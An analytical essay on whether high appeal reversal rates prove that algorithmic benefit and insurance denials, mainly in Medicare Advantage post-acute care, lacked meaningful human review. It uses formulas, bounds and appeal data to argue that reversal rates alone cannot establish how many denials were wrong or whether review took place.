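# What appeal reversal rates show about human review of algorithmic denials

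## How does an algorithm come to deny a claim, and where does a person step in?

An algorithmic denial is a refusal to grant a benefit or pay for a service, based on software output. The software may be a statistical model that forecasts how long a patient will need nursing care, or a simple rule that compares two sets of income records. Health insurers in the United States use such tools to process requests for treatment. Michigan used one to identify fraud among people who had claimed unemployment benefits. The Australian government's Robodebt scheme used one to calculate debts that the government then demanded from welfare recipients.

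Organizations that use algorithms to help deny claims usually say that a person makes the decision. Critics reply that appeals overturn so many of the denials that no person can have reviewed them properly. To judge whether the critics are right, we need to know who handles a case, at what stage, and what that person can change, all of which differ a good deal between systems.

The path from claim to denial is long and well documented in Medicare Advantage, the subject of much of the American debate. Medicare is the US federal health insurance program for people aged 65 and over, and in Medicare Advantage private insurers deliver its benefits for a fixed payment per member. The insurers control spending partly through prior authorization, an approval that a doctor or hospital must obtain before giving care. In 2026, 95 percent of members belong to plans that require it for a stay in a skilled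 nursing facility, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), from the health policy research organization KFF. These facilities provide short-term nursing and therapy, a form of post-acute care, meaning care after a hospital stay.

### From the hospital's request to the denial notice

Suppose a patient has had surgery for a broken hip and the hospital's doctors want her to go to a skilled nursing facility. Hospital staff send a request to her plan, or to a contractor that manages post-acute care for the plan. One contractor, naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, processed half of all such requests in the June 2024 records of 19 insurers, according to *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the federal health department's inspector general (HHS OIG).

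The request must include the physician's notes, the therapists' evaluations, and evidence of how well the patient walks, dresses and thinks. In its *Clinical Documentation Submission Requirements* (2022), naviHealth warned hospitals that missing records could delay a request or lead to a denial. A patient who qualifies for the care can therefore be denied because someone left a therapist's note out of the file.

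The software is first used while the patient is still in hospital. The insurer Highmark, which operates mainly in Pennsylvania and West Virginia, explained the steps to hospitals and nursing facilities in its *Post-Acute Care Management Program for Medicare Advantage Members*. A naviHealth care coordinator, who handles the case day to day, enters the patient's physical function, other illnesses and living situation into a program called nH Predict. The program compares her with a database of more than six million patient records. Its report names a suitable setting for her recovery and forecasts her length of stay, hours of therapy, likely improvement and risk of returning to hospital.

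Under federal rules that took effect in 2024, a plan may refuse post-acute care in a particular setting only if the patient fails traditional Medicare's coverage criteria for that setting, so the forecast alone is not legal grounds for a denial. Someone still has to compare the patient's file with those criteria. Highmark tells facilities to expect an answer within a day of receipt if a request clearly meets the criteria, and the first approval usually covers three to five days of care.

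A request that does not appear to meet the criteria goes to a second reviewer. At naviHealth this is a medical director, a physician hired by the insurer or its contractor to sign denials on medical grounds. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Organization determinations*, a physician "or other appropriate health care professional" with sufficient expertise must review an expected denial for lack of medical necessity before the plan issues it. According to *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, insurers told investigators that only physician reviewers issue final denials of this kind, which is slightly more than the rule requires.

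The plan then sends the denial notice to the patient and the hospital. Since the start of 2026, plans have had seven days to answer a standard request and 72 hours to answer an urgent one, and Healthcare Dive reported that they must also give a specific reason for a denial. The patient's doctor can then ask for a "peer-to-peer" call with the medical director, which Highmark recommends when additional clinical information might change the outcome. The call is not a formal appeal, so a denial that the medical director withdraws afterward may never appear in the appeal statistics.

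### The appeal against a refused admission

The patient, or her doctor on her behalf, has 65 days to ask the plan to reconsider. According to Medicare's public guide, *Appeals in Medicare health plans*, the plan then has 30 days to decide on care the patient has not yet received, or 72 hours if waiting could seriously harm her. Only the 72-hour decision is of much use to a patient in the hospital.

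Federal rules require someone other than the first decision-maker to conduct this reconsideration, and a physician with relevant expertise must decide questions of medical necessity. That reviewer may work for a different company. In Highmark's program, naviHealth issues the denial and Highmark hears any appeal filed before admission, but appeals that a facility files after the patient is discharged go back to naviHealth.

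If the plan upholds any part of its denial, the patient does not have to request an outside review. The plan must send the case file to an Independent Review Entity, a contractor with its own doctors that works for the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare. According to CMS's *Reconsideration by Part C Independent Review Entity (IRE)*, C2C Innovative Solutions replaced Maximus as the reviewer on May 1, 2026. The reviewer has the same time limits, 72 hours for urgent cases and 30 days for standard requests about future care.

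The next level of appeal is a hearing before an administrative law judge. According to CMS's *Hearing by an Administrative Law Judge (ALJ)*, any party except the insurer may request one after losing before the independent reviewer. The patient has 60 days to ask, and in 2026 the dispute must be worth at least $200. The judge usually hears testimony by telephone or video. Further appeals go to the Medicare Appeals Council and then, for disputes of at least $1,960, to a federal district court.

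### The appeal against ending a stay

A patient approved for admission can still lose coverage during the stay. The first approval lasts only days. The facility then sends updated records and the care coordinator reviews the case again, with a new nH Predict assessment about every seven to ten days. Home & Community Care Transitions (2024), the contractor formerly called naviHealth, told facilities in North Carolina that it authorizes continued care and announces the last covered day.

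The facility then gives the patient a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage, normally at least two days before payment stops. She has until noon on the day before coverage ends to file a fast appeal with a Quality Improvement Organization, an independent body under contract to Medicare. The organization examines her records and decides within days. If she loses, she can ask it to reconsider, and then go to an administrative law judge.

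On this route, an outside body hears the first appeal. On the admission route, the insurer hears it and can reverse its own denial before any outsider sees the file. A first-stage reversal therefore reflects an independent clinician's judgment on this route, but the insurer's change of mind on the admission route.

The two routes are easy to confuse because the evidence comes from both. Much of the litigation concerns stays that insurers cut short. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) against UnitedHealth, in the case named after the patient Gene Lokken, devotes a large part to such stays but also alleges wrongly refused admissions. The best recent data, from HHS OIG and the Senate investigators, count requests for admission, and a reversal rate for those requests cannot simply be applied to stays cut short.

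### Three other routes

When a private insurer refuses payment after care, the patient has already been treated and the doctor's records already exist. Software checks the diagnosis and procedure codes against the insurer's rules, and a mismatch can lead to a denial before anyone has asked for those records. Under the federal rules for most employer plans, the patient has 180 days to appeal to the plan, which must give the case to someone who neither made the first decision nor reports to the person who did. If that appeal fails and the denial depended on medical judgment, the patient can usually request an independent review within four months. A Medicare Advantage plan must forward the file for independent review itself, but here the patient has to ask, so no independent reviewer rules on the denial if the patient gives up after the first refusal.

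In an unemployment fraud case, the agency has often already paid the money and wants it back, with a penalty. Michigan's system compared what claimants and employers had reported and sent a questionnaire when the two conflicted. If a claimant did not reply, the software could issue a finding of fraud. The claimant could protest to the agency, usually within 30 days, and then go to an administrative law judge, a state appeals body and the courts. The issues were what the person earned and whether they meant to deceive, not a doctor's judgment. A data match can help establish earnings but provides very little evidence of intent.

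Australia's Robodebt system also started from a mismatch. It took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's fortnights, and compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight. It asked the person to explain any difference and calculated a debt if they didn't explain it adequately. The recipient then had to disprove the debt, and might need payslips from years earlier to do so. Someone who disputed the debt could ask for an internal review by an officer of the welfare agency, then go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal and, on a point of law, to the Federal Court.

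### What the software does and what the person does

Software can play three roles in these routes. One is to advise a reviewer, by giving a forecast or picking out a passage in the medical record. UnitedHealthcare approved a tool that picks out passages in April 2021. Minutes obtained by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations describe the tool as "never a valid source to justify approval or denial" and record that it cut the time for reviewing a request by six to ten minutes. The reviewer still decides, though perhaps faster and with attention already directed to one part of the file.

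Software can also sort requests for human review. The same UnitedHealthcare committee considered a model that would approve some requests automatically and set aside the rest for staff. The model's weights included how often the company already denied the service and how much money an automatic approval would save. Such software issues no denials, but it determines which requests a person sees, and the minutes show that denials rose in early testing. The company attributed the rise to evidence that the original reviewers had missed. The figures are also consistent with reviewers treating flagged requests as suspect, and the minutes do not establish which explanation is right.

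In auto-adjudication, software issues the decision itself, with no person involved. Medicare Advantage insurers say they allow this only for approvals, but Michigan and Australia allowed it for findings against people.

Whether a program advises or decides depends on the employer as much as on the program. Highmark calls the nH Predict assessment a guideline, but according to its guide, the resulting report also determines the "precise level of therapy intensity" a patient needs. If managers discipline staff who depart from a forecast, as the Lokken plaintiffs allege, the forecast decides the case in practice, even if it is called a guideline.

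People can step in before the decision, at signature, or on appeal. Before the decision, a care coordinator or benefits officer can correct a wrong entry, ask for a missing record, or approve the request outright. Mistakes are easiest to fix at this point, and a correction may go unrecorded. At signature, the medical director sees a case that others have already assembled and marked as a likely denial, and can refuse to sign. On appeal, a new person reviews the case, often with new documents and always with an objection from the patient or doctor to answer. The claim that a human reviews every denial refers to signature, while evidence from appeals comes after both the file and the reviewer have changed.

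### The measures, and the inference

The reversal rate is the share of appealed denials that a later decision overturns in full or in part. The federal data behind KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) measure reversals this way, counting only those that insurers made themselves at reconsideration. The appeal rate is the share of all denials that anyone appeals. The override rate is the share of the software's recommendations that a reviewer changes before the decision goes out. In a nominal review, a person signs the decision but has no real chance, time or freedom to change it.

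Override rates and appeal reversal rates can differ widely, as this hypothetical example shows. Software recommends denial in 1,000 cases, and medical directors approve 50 of them instead, an override rate of 5 percent. Of the 950 patients denied, 95 appeal, an appeal rate of 10 percent. The insurer reverses 76 of those denials, a reversal rate of 80 percent. Appeals therefore overturn 8 percent of all denials, and 855 patients never appeal.

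Critics of algorithmic denial infer from the 80 percent reversal rate on appeal that whoever signed the appealed denials did not meaningfully review them. The Lokken complaint cites high reversal rates as proof of "the lack of human review involved in the coverage denial process". The critics reason that a competent reviewer with time to read the file would have caught most of the wrong denials before they went out.

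## What can a reversal rate prove about human review?

However carefully a medical director or benefits officer reviewed a denial before signing it, the reversal rate depends on whether patients appeal and whether a second reviewer sides with them. The critics are therefore judging the original review by a number that these later decisions affect.

### The rate as a formula

Call a denial wrong if the person met the legal criteria for the benefit, and right if the person did not. The reversal rate, R, then depends on five quantities:

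R = [w·a₁·r₁ + (1 − w)·a₂·r₂] / [w·a₁ + (1 − w)·a₂]

w is the share of issued denials that are wrong. People appeal a share a₁ of the wrong denials and a share a₂ of the correct ones. An appeal against a wrong denial succeeds with probability r₁, and an appeal against a correct denial succeeds with probability r₂. The top of the fraction counts successful appeals, and the bottom counts all appeals.

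Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials, of which 200 are wrong. Patients appeal a quarter of the wrong denials (50 cases) and 5 percent of the right ones (40 cases). Appeal reviewers reverse 45 of the 50 wrong denials and 4 of the 40 right ones. That makes 49 reversals in 90 appeals, a reversal rate of 54 percent, although only 20 percent of all denials were wrong. The two percentages are sure to match only if patients appeal right and wrong denials equally often and appeal reviewers make no mistakes.

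If appeal reviewers really make no mistakes, so that r₁ is 1 and r₂ is 0, the formula shrinks to a relation between odds:

R / (1 − R) = [w / (1 − w)] × [a₁ / a₂]

The odds that an appeal succeeds equal the odds that a denial is wrong, multiplied by the ratio of the appeal rate for wrong denials to the appeal rate for right ones. If people appeal wrong denials at 15 times the rate of right ones, and half of all denials are wrong, the odds are 15 to 1, or a reversal rate of 94 percent.

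An outsider normally has two published figures, the reversal rate and the appeal rate, and five unknowns. They can't calculate w from those figures, but they can set limits on it.

### How many of the denials were wrong?

Patients and their doctors appealed 18 percent of the skilled nursing facility denials that HHS OIG counted for June 2024, and insurers reversed 95 percent of the appealed denials. If we assume for now that the insurers decided every appeal correctly, then out of every 100 denials, 17.1 were wrong and reversed, 0.9 were right and upheld, and 82 were never appealed. The share of denials that were wrong could therefore be anywhere from 17.1 percent, if all 82 were right, to 99.1 percent, if all 82 were wrong.

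*Private Medicare Denies Long-Term and Rehab Care at Exceedingly High Rates* (Awesome Capital, 2026) reports raw counts of 2,313 reversals in 2,445 appeals, out of about 13,500 denials. These counts give almost the same range.

KFF's figures allow the same calculation for all Medicare Advantage services in 2024. KFF also gives June 2024 appeal rates for two costlier kinds of post-acute facility: inpatient rehabilitation facilities, which treat people recovering from strokes and similar illnesses, and long-term care hospitals, which take patients with several serious conditions.

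| Denied service | Appeal rate | Reversal rate | Lowest possible share wrong | Highest possible share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 18% | 95% | 17.1% | 99.1% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facility | 31% | 43% | 13.3% | 82.3% |
| Long-term care hospital | 36% | 36% | 13.0% | 77.0% |
| All services, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% | 97.8% |

The reversal rate for nursing facilities is more than two and a half times the rate for long-term care hospitals, but their floors differ by only about four percentage points. The floor is the appeal rate multiplied by the reversal rate, so a high reversal rate on few appeals can establish about as much error as a modest rate on many. The gap between floor and ceiling is always the share of denials that nobody appealed. Kaiser patients appealed 1.6 percent of denials in 2024 and won 51 percent of those appeals, so the error rate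 could be anywhere from 0.8 to 99.2 percent, a range too wide to provide much information.

Adding more months of data would not help. Manski's *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) distinguishes statistical imprecision, which shrinks as a sample grows, from identification problems, which do not. A bigger sample of denials contains more appeals, but also proportionately more denials that nobody appealed.

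In 1954 the statisticians Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey proposed worst-case bounds of this kind for surveys with missing answers, but Cochran later thought the resulting figures were too large to be useful. Manski, who began the formal analysis of such bounds in 1989, argues that researchers who get a wide range should accept that they cannot conclude as much as they would like.

The usual way to fill in the missing cases is to assume that they resemble the observed ones. Here that would mean that 95 percent of all the nursing facility denials were wrong, including the ones nobody appealed. Reading the 95 percent as the insurers' error rate requires this assumption, which Manski thinks is rarely credible outside a well-run experiment. HHS OIG did not make it. The office concluded that insurers had initially denied some patients medically necessary care, and it expressed concern about the denials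 that nobody appealed. The floor supports that conclusion if the reversals corrected real errors, and the size of the uncontested group justifies the concern.

### Which denials do people appeal?

Narrowing the range requires knowing something about why people appeal. Law and economics scholars have worked on a similar problem since Priest and Klein argued in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984) that the cases that reach trial are neither a random nor a representative sample of all disputes.

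Their model places each dispute on a line, according to how far the defendant's conduct departed from the legal standard. Both sides know the standard, but each estimates where the case lies with its own error. Each side then estimates the plaintiff's chance of winning, and they go to trial if the plaintiff's estimate exceeds the defendant's by more than (C − S)/J, where C is the total cost of a trial to both sides, S is their total cost of settling, and J is the sum in dispute. They settle cases far from the standard because both can see who will win. Near the standard, small errors in placing the case produce large disagreements about the plaintiff's chance. If the plaintiff places the case exactly on the standard and the defendant places it one standard deviation lower, their estimates differ by 34 percentage points. If the plaintiff places it two standard deviations below the standard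 and the defendant again places it one standard deviation lower, their estimates differ by only about 2 points.

Trials are therefore mostly close calls. In the model, the share of trials that plaintiffs win approaches half as the parties' estimates become more accurate, whatever the overall mix of disputes. Priest and Klein thought win rates therefore could not support conclusions about the law, the quality of the cases or the people deciding them. On that view, reversal rates would be useless for judging reviewers.

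Klerman and Lee report in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (2025) that nearly every later model and most of the evidence confirm Priest and Klein's idea that contested cases differ from settled ones. Priest and Klein's 50 percent prediction has held up badly, as has their claim that win rates support no conclusions. They took a trial rate of about 1 percent to mean that 99 percent of cases settled. But courts dispose of many cases by motion, and only about two thirds of American cases settle, so selection is weaker than they supposed.

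The direction of selection also varies. In the malpractice study that Klerman and Lee consider perhaps the best test, experts read the files of both settled and tried claims. Parties went to trial on 10 percent of the claims that involved a real medical error and 23 percent of those that did not, presumably because doctors' insurers had settled the strong ones. Klerman found the opposite in thirteenth-century private prosecutions, where defendants were guilty in 82 percent of the litigated cases and 37 percent of the settled ones. So nobody can assume that contested cases are stronger or weaker than the rest without looking at the particular system.

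There is good reason to expect people to appeal wrong insurance denials more often than right ones. Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, argued that an appeals system works cheaply because it draws on what losing parties know about mistakes. For example, a surgeon who has seen that a patient can't get out of bed knows something that a remote reviewer may not.

Other factors weaken the link between error and appeal. A patient with a new hip may not know the coverage criteria, and whether anyone appeals may depend on her family or on how many staff the hospital has to handle appeals. The HHS OIG report's lead author said in a news story in the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026) that people who did not appeal may have received cheaper care instead, such as help at home, which the investigation did not examine. The peer-to-peer call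 can also remove the most obvious errors before anyone files an appeal, much as settlement removes strong malpractice claims before trial.

In the June 2024 figures, the estimated share of nursing facility denials that were wrong depends heavily on what share of the wrong ones patients appealed. The estimates here still assume that insurers decided appeals correctly. If patients appealed every wrong denial, 17 percent of denials were wrong. The figure rises to 34 percent if they appealed half of the wrong ones, 57 percent if they appealed 30 percent, and 95 percent if they appealed wrong and right denials equally often. Shavell's argument excludes only the possibility that people appeal right denials more often than wrong ones, so it lowers the ceiling only from 99.1 to 95 percent.

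*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a work on prediction with missing data, describes a bounded-variation assumption, which limits how far the missing cases can differ from the observed ones. It is a middle ground between assuming that the two groups match and assuming nothing about the missing cases. The paper warns that the assumption's credibility depends on the context. If the error rate among uncontested nursing facility denials is between 10 and 60 percentage points below the 95 percent found among contested ones, then between 46 and 87 percent of all denials were wrong. This range is narrower than it would be with no assumption, but the 10 and the 60 are guesses, and a skeptic could choose others.

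### From wrong denials to missing review

Knowing exactly how many denials were wrong would not show whether anyone had reviewed them. Reviewers see only the proposals that the software or a care coordinator sends them, so the number of errors also depends on the quality of those proposals. A careless reviewer who receives mostly sound proposals can let through as many errors as a careful reviewer who receives mostly bad ones.

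Suppose software proposes 1,000 denials, and half of them are wrong. People appeal 30 percent of wrong denials and 2 percent of right ones, and appeal reviewers always decide correctly. In one office, an employee signs every proposal without reading it. In another, a reviewer reads each file, approves 80 percent of the requests the software was wrong to deny, and signs all the right denials.

| Per 1,000 proposed denials | Signed unread | Reviewer catches 80% of errors |
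|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials issued | 500 | 100 |
| Right denials issued | 500 | 500 |
| Appeals against wrong denials | 150 | 30 |
| Appeals against right denials | 10 | 10 |
| Reversal rate | 94% | 75% |
| Reversals | 150 | 30 |

The careful reviewer corrected 400 of 500 errors, and three quarters of the appeals still succeeded. A 75 percent reversal rate therefore doesn't prove that nobody reads the files, though a critic who saw only that figure would probably say it does. The rate stays high because people appeal wrong denials 15 times as often as right ones. Catching four in five errors cuts the odds that a denial is wrong from 1 to 1 down to 1 to 5, but the difference in appeal rates raises the odds among appealed cases to 3 to 1. To lower the reversal rate to half, the reviewer would have to catch about 467 of the 500 errors.

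Reversal rates are even harder to compare between offices that use different software. Imagine an office where an employee signs every proposed denial without reading it, but only 10 percent of the software's proposals are wrong. The office issues 100 wrong denials and 900 right ones, and receives 30 appeals against the wrong ones and 18 against the right ones. Its reversal rate is 62.5 percent, well below that of the office with the careful reviewer, so a ranking by reversal rate would place it ahead of that office even though its employee reviews nothing.

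The critics have a better argument, based on the floor. If at least 17.1 percent of issued denials were wrong, the insurer has to explain how they got past its reviewers. A reviewer who catches 80 percent of errors and never approves a request by mistake would produce that error rate only if about 51 percent of the proposed denials had been wrong. If 20 percent of the proposals had been wrong, the reviewer caught fewer than one error in five. So an insurer that accepts the floor cannot easily defend both its reviewers and the software and staff that propose the denials.

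That argument still does not show that the review was nominal. A physician can read a file attentively for half an hour and get it wrong because the insurer taught her the criteria incorrectly or because a forecast on the screen swayed her. Distinguishing her mistake from a rushed signature takes evidence about the review itself, such as how long it lasted and how often reviewers disagreed with the recommendations they received. The argument also assumes that every reversal corrected an error, which is doubtful for three reasons.

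### New documents, concessions and different standards

Appeals often include documents that the first reviewer never had, and KFF acknowledges that a high reversal rate could reflect incomplete initial requests. Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* reports that the insurers' trade association made the same point in response to HHS OIG.

A denial can be wrong given the file the reviewer had, or right given that file but wrong about the patient. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 denials, the reviewer misread a complete file in 100. In another 300, the patient qualified, but the file lacked the therapist's note that would have proved it. The other 600 would have been right even on the full record. People appeal 30 percent of the 400 denials in the first two groups and 2 percent of the other 600, and every appeal includes the full record. The appeal reviewers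 reverse 120 of the 132 appealed denials, or 91 percent, but only 30 of those reversals involve a misread file.

The missing note does not necessarily excuse the reviewer, though. A reviewer with enough time could have asked the hospital for it, and one who automatically denies every incomplete request is hardly exercising judgment. Assessing the first review therefore requires knowing whether the appeals that succeeded included new evidence and whether the first reviewer could have obtained it. If an insurer reverses a denial on an unchanged file, missing documents cannot explain the reversal.

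An insurer may also reverse a denial that it still believes was right. If a Medicare Advantage plan upholds its denial on appeal, the case automatically goes to independent review. KFF points out that losing there would hurt the plan's star ratings, the quality scores that Medicare publishes, so an insurer that expects few appeals may prefer to reverse the denial itself. In Priest and Klein's terms, the insurer's own reversal is closer to a settlement than to a verdict, and the independent review is the trial. The reversal rate at the insurer's stage therefore partly measures how often insurers settle.

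In the formula, concessions raise r₂, the success rate of appeals against right denials. In the office with the careful reviewer, 10 of the 40 appeals were against right denials. If the insurer gives in on nine of those ten, the reversal rate rises from 75 to 97.5 percent with no change in the reviewer's work. If the insurer concedes every appeal, the rate is 100 percent whatever the share of wrong denials. UnitedHealth came close to that rate in June 2024. It received 42 percent of the nursing facility appeals and reversed the denial in 99.7 percent of them, so it upheld about three denials in roughly 1,000. The rate alone does not show whether nearly all of the appealed denials were wrong or the company had largely stopped defending them.

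An insurer that concedes every appeal still refuses care to the patients who never appeal, 82 percent of those denied in the June 2024 data, so a policy of conceding does not justify the original denials. The outcomes of independent review would not show whether those denials were sound either, because an insurer that concedes its weak cases sends only its strong ones to the outside reviewer. A low reversal rate there could result from good decisions or from careful choice of which denials to defend.

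The last difficulty is that the appeal body may apply a different test. Suppose the first reviewer reads the phrase "needs daily skilled care" strictly and the appeal reviewer reads it generously. This moves the standard on Priest and Klein's line, so every patient whose condition falls between the two readings loses at first and wins on appeal, even if both reviewers studied the file with care.

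In the US disability benefits program, which Social Security runs, state agencies first decide claims from paper records, and administrative law judges then decide contested claims afresh. Cato Institute's *What We Should Do about Social Security Disability* attributes the resulting reversals to the statute and outdated case law, and defends the judges. *Reviewing Administrative Review*, a study of nearly four million decisions from 2010 to 2014, found that the program's Appeals Council, which reviews the judges' decisions, cannot weigh all the facts again, so some wrong decisions stand. The Council also has to reverse for harmless errors, meaning mistakes that made no difference to the result. In the formula, the limits on factual review lower r₁ and the reversals for harmless errors raise r₂.

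A court that sends a disability case back for a better explanation has not found that the claimant qualifies, so a count that combines these cases with outright reversals is weak evidence of how many people the agency wrongly turned away. Still, people have long read such reversals as evidence of breakdown. Mashaw remarked in *How Much of What Quality?* that a neutral observer might conclude the system was "wildly out of control", because federal courts reversed or sent back nearly half of the disability denials that claimants took to them.

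### Why a low rate proves no more

Critics sometimes go easier on insurers with low reversal rates, but the formula doesn't justify this. Suppose that the office that signs every denial unread, where half of the denials are wrong, has appeal reviewers who are nearly as perfunctory. They see the same file, with the same software forecast on top, and reverse only one wrong denial in ten. The 160 appeals then produce 15 reversals, a rate of 9 percent. By this measure the office looks ten times better than before, but patients are worse off because appeals now correct few of the wrong denials.

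Indiscriminate appealing also lowers the reversal rate. Suppose a hospital chain hired a service to appeal every denial automatically. With honest appeals, the rate in that office would fall to 50 percent, from 94 percent when patients chose whether to appeal, even though the denials were the same. The hospitals' appeals would have caused the drop, so a regulator would be wrong to credit the insurer with an improvement.

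A reversal rate can also stay the same when real review takes place. The best evidence comes from the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes over US veterans' benefits. The Board selected draft decisions at random for a team of attorneys to check for legal errors. If the attorneys found one, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the decision before issuing it. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* (2020), by Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, compares checked and unchecked decisions using records of more than 500,000 cases.

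Random selection solves the problem that makes most reversal rates impossible to interpret. The two groups started with the same mix of cases, kinds of claimants and reviewing courts, so any difference in later reversals had to come from the check. A companion study of nearly 600,000 cases from 2002 to 2016 (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) found no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals, and its estimates were precise enough to rule one out.

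Attorneys did read those drafts, so the unchanged reversal rate does not show that reviewers were missing. Ho and colleagues traced the failure to the Board's performance measure, an "accuracy" score that worked against correcting errors. Ames and colleagues concluded that the Board had used the program to placate Congress and other overseers with the appearance of accuracy. Ames had run the quality review office and, according to the Stanford institute SIEPR, came to suspect that its work was not helping veterans. The veterans' data support the charge that human review made no difference, but not the charge that no review took place, which critics of algorithmic denial tend to conflate with it.

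### What the rate is good for

Reversal rates are useful for comparing groups, as the veterans' study did. Klerman and Lee argue that outcomes in contested cases can support conclusions across decision-makers or over time, even when a single win rate supports none. If two medical directors handle randomly assigned requests for the same service, under the same documentation rules, the same kinds of patients appeal against both. A large gap between their reversal rates then probably reflects a difference between the directors. Similarly, a large change in one office's reversal rate after it adopts new software probably reflects the software, provided that nothing else changed at the same time.

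*Reviewing Administrative Review* gives a way to check whether a system's appeals can support such comparisons. If appeals catch bad decisions, people should appeal more often against harsher judges, meaning those who grant fewer claims than colleagues in the same office. Appeal bodies should reverse those judges more often, and judges should grant more claims after a reversal. Disability appeals failed the test on reversals because, on average, the Appeals Council did not distinguish between harsh and generous judges. An insurer's appeal reviewers could fail it too, and then comparing medical directors by reversal rate would show very little.

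The number of reversals per 1,000 proposed denials is often more useful than the reversal rate. In the two offices above, a careful reviewer reduced it from 150 to 30, and wrong denials fell by the same proportion, while the reversal rate fell only from 94 to 75 percent. Proposed denials are an internal figure, so outsiders may have to use reversals per 1,000 requests, which changes in the same way if the software flags about the same share of requests for denial. Both numbers also change with how readily people appeal, but they respond much more sharply to the quality of review than the reversal rate does.

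Reversal rates also help show where something unusual is happening. According to Awesome Capital, insurers' reversal rates in June 2024 ranged from 14 percent at Humana to 86 percent at Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan for inpatient rehabilitation, and from 10 percent at CVS Health to 69 percent at Elevance for long-term care hospitals. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* highlighted a similar spread. These insurers were judging similar requests in the same month under the same federal criteria, and differences in their patients are unlikely to explain the whole spread. But the rates alone don't show which end of the range deserves suspicion. Humana's 14 percent may reflect sound denials or appeal reviewers who rarely overturn denials.

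The reversal rate is a fair guide to where auditors should start. A unit with a high reversal rate and a low appeal rate has many uncontested denials that may well contain errors, and a unit with a suspiciously low reversal rate may have an appeal stage that needs inspection. Medicare Advantage patients left about 3.6 million denials unappealed in 2024, far too many to read, so auditors have to choose. The Board of Veterans' Appeals monitors what a higher court does with its decisions and also checks a random sample of drafts, although GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, found shortcomings in how the Board calculates its published accuracy rate.

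Making a low reversal rate a target would be a mistake. *Biased Judgments without Biased Judges* (Hübert, 2019) presents a formal model in which an unbiased judge who is sufficiently averse to reversal favors the party with more resources, because only that party can appeal. A medical director whose bonus depended on a low reversal rate would have a similar reason to approve requests from hospitals with busy appeals departments and keep denying everyone else. The remaining wrong denials would be those least likely to be appealed. An insurer could lower its rate even faster by upholding more denials on appeal.

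## What do appeals and audits show in Medicare Advantage?

Evidence on wrong denials in Medicare Advantage comes from two sources. The first is appeal records, which cover every year since 2019 and are broken down by type of facility for June 2024. The second is a random sample of denials from June 2019, which outside coding experts and physicians reviewed for the federal health department's inspector general. Because the sample includes denials that nobody contested, it provides a check on what the appeal figures seem to imply.

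### Appeals across all services

Insurers made 52.8 million prior authorization decisions in 2024, according to KFF, and denied 4.1 million requests, or 7.7 percent, in full or in part. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the denials, roughly 470,000, and insurers reversed 80.7 percent of the appealed denials, roughly 380,000. About a quarter of all denials were partial. For example, an insurer might approve 10 of 14 therapy sessions, and granting two more on appeal would count as a reversal.

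The reversal rate on appeal has been above 80 percent every year since 2019, when it was 82 percent according to KFF's *New OIG Report Examines Prior Authorization Denials in Medicaid MCOs* (2023). From 2019 to 2024, the appeal rate rose from 7.5 to 11.5 percent, and the number of denials reversed rose from about 6 to about 9 of every 100. The four extra appeals per 100 denials therefore succeeded nearly 80 percent of the time. If patients in 2019 had already been appealing most of the denials they could win, the extra appeals should have succeeded less often. The denials may have changed, but the pattern suggests that many denials that patients could win are still not appealed.

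Appeal, reversal and denial rates vary widely among insurers. CVS members appealed 19.9 percent of denials in 2024, while Kaiser members appealed 1.6 percent. Centene reversed 95.5 percent of the denials its members appealed. Denial rates ranged from 4.2 percent at Elevance to 12.8 percent at UnitedHealth, but Elevance received 3.0 approval requests per member and UnitedHealth only 1.0. Both companies therefore issued about 13 denials per 100 members. Elevance's denial rate is lower mainly because it requires approval for much more care.

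### Why 67 percent is not a drop from 80.7 percent

Insurers reversed 67 percent of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage in 2025, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). The rate ranged from 40 percent at Kaiser Permanente to more than 90 percent at Centene. The overall rate was 47 percent in Medicaid managed care, where private plans deliver public insurance for people with low incomes, and 43 percent in the federally run Marketplace, where individuals buy coverage under the Affordable Care Act (ACA).

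KFF had to calculate the two rates differently, so the difference between them doesn't show that insurers have started to deny more carefully since 2024 or become tougher on appeal.

For 2024, KFF could add up the numbers of appeals and reversals across all insurers. For 2025, it used percentages that insurers had posted on their websites under a new federal rule, which does not require them to publish the counts. It collected percentages from the six largest Medicare Advantage insurers, which cover 69 percent of all members, and weighted them by enrollment.

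Suppose two insurers have a million members each. One receives 9,000 appeals and reverses 90 percent of the denials, and the other receives 1,000 and reverses 40 percent. Together they reverse 85 percent of the appealed denials, but the average of their rates weighted by enrollment is 65 percent. Kaiser members file very few appeals, so Kaiser's low reversal rate lowers an enrollment-weighted average much more than it lowers the rate across all appeals.

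The 2025 rate also leaves out urgent requests, because insurers did not have to publish appeal results for those. A hospital that needs to discharge a patient has good reason to mark its request urgent, so the 2025 rate probably misses many of the nursing facility appeals that insurers almost always grant. The 2024 data cover only the insurer's own reconsideration, while under federal guidance insurers should combine internal and external appeals in the 2025 data. That guidance appears to date from early 2026, shortly before the March 31 posting deadline, and some insurers may not have followed it.

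### Post-acute care in June 2024

For its two June 2026 reports, HHS OIG counted the requests that 19 insurers processed in one month. Those insurers covered 29.3 million people, or 86 percent of Medicare Advantage members, according to Healthcare Dive. HHS OIG acknowledged that it could not tell from the data which denials were inappropriate.

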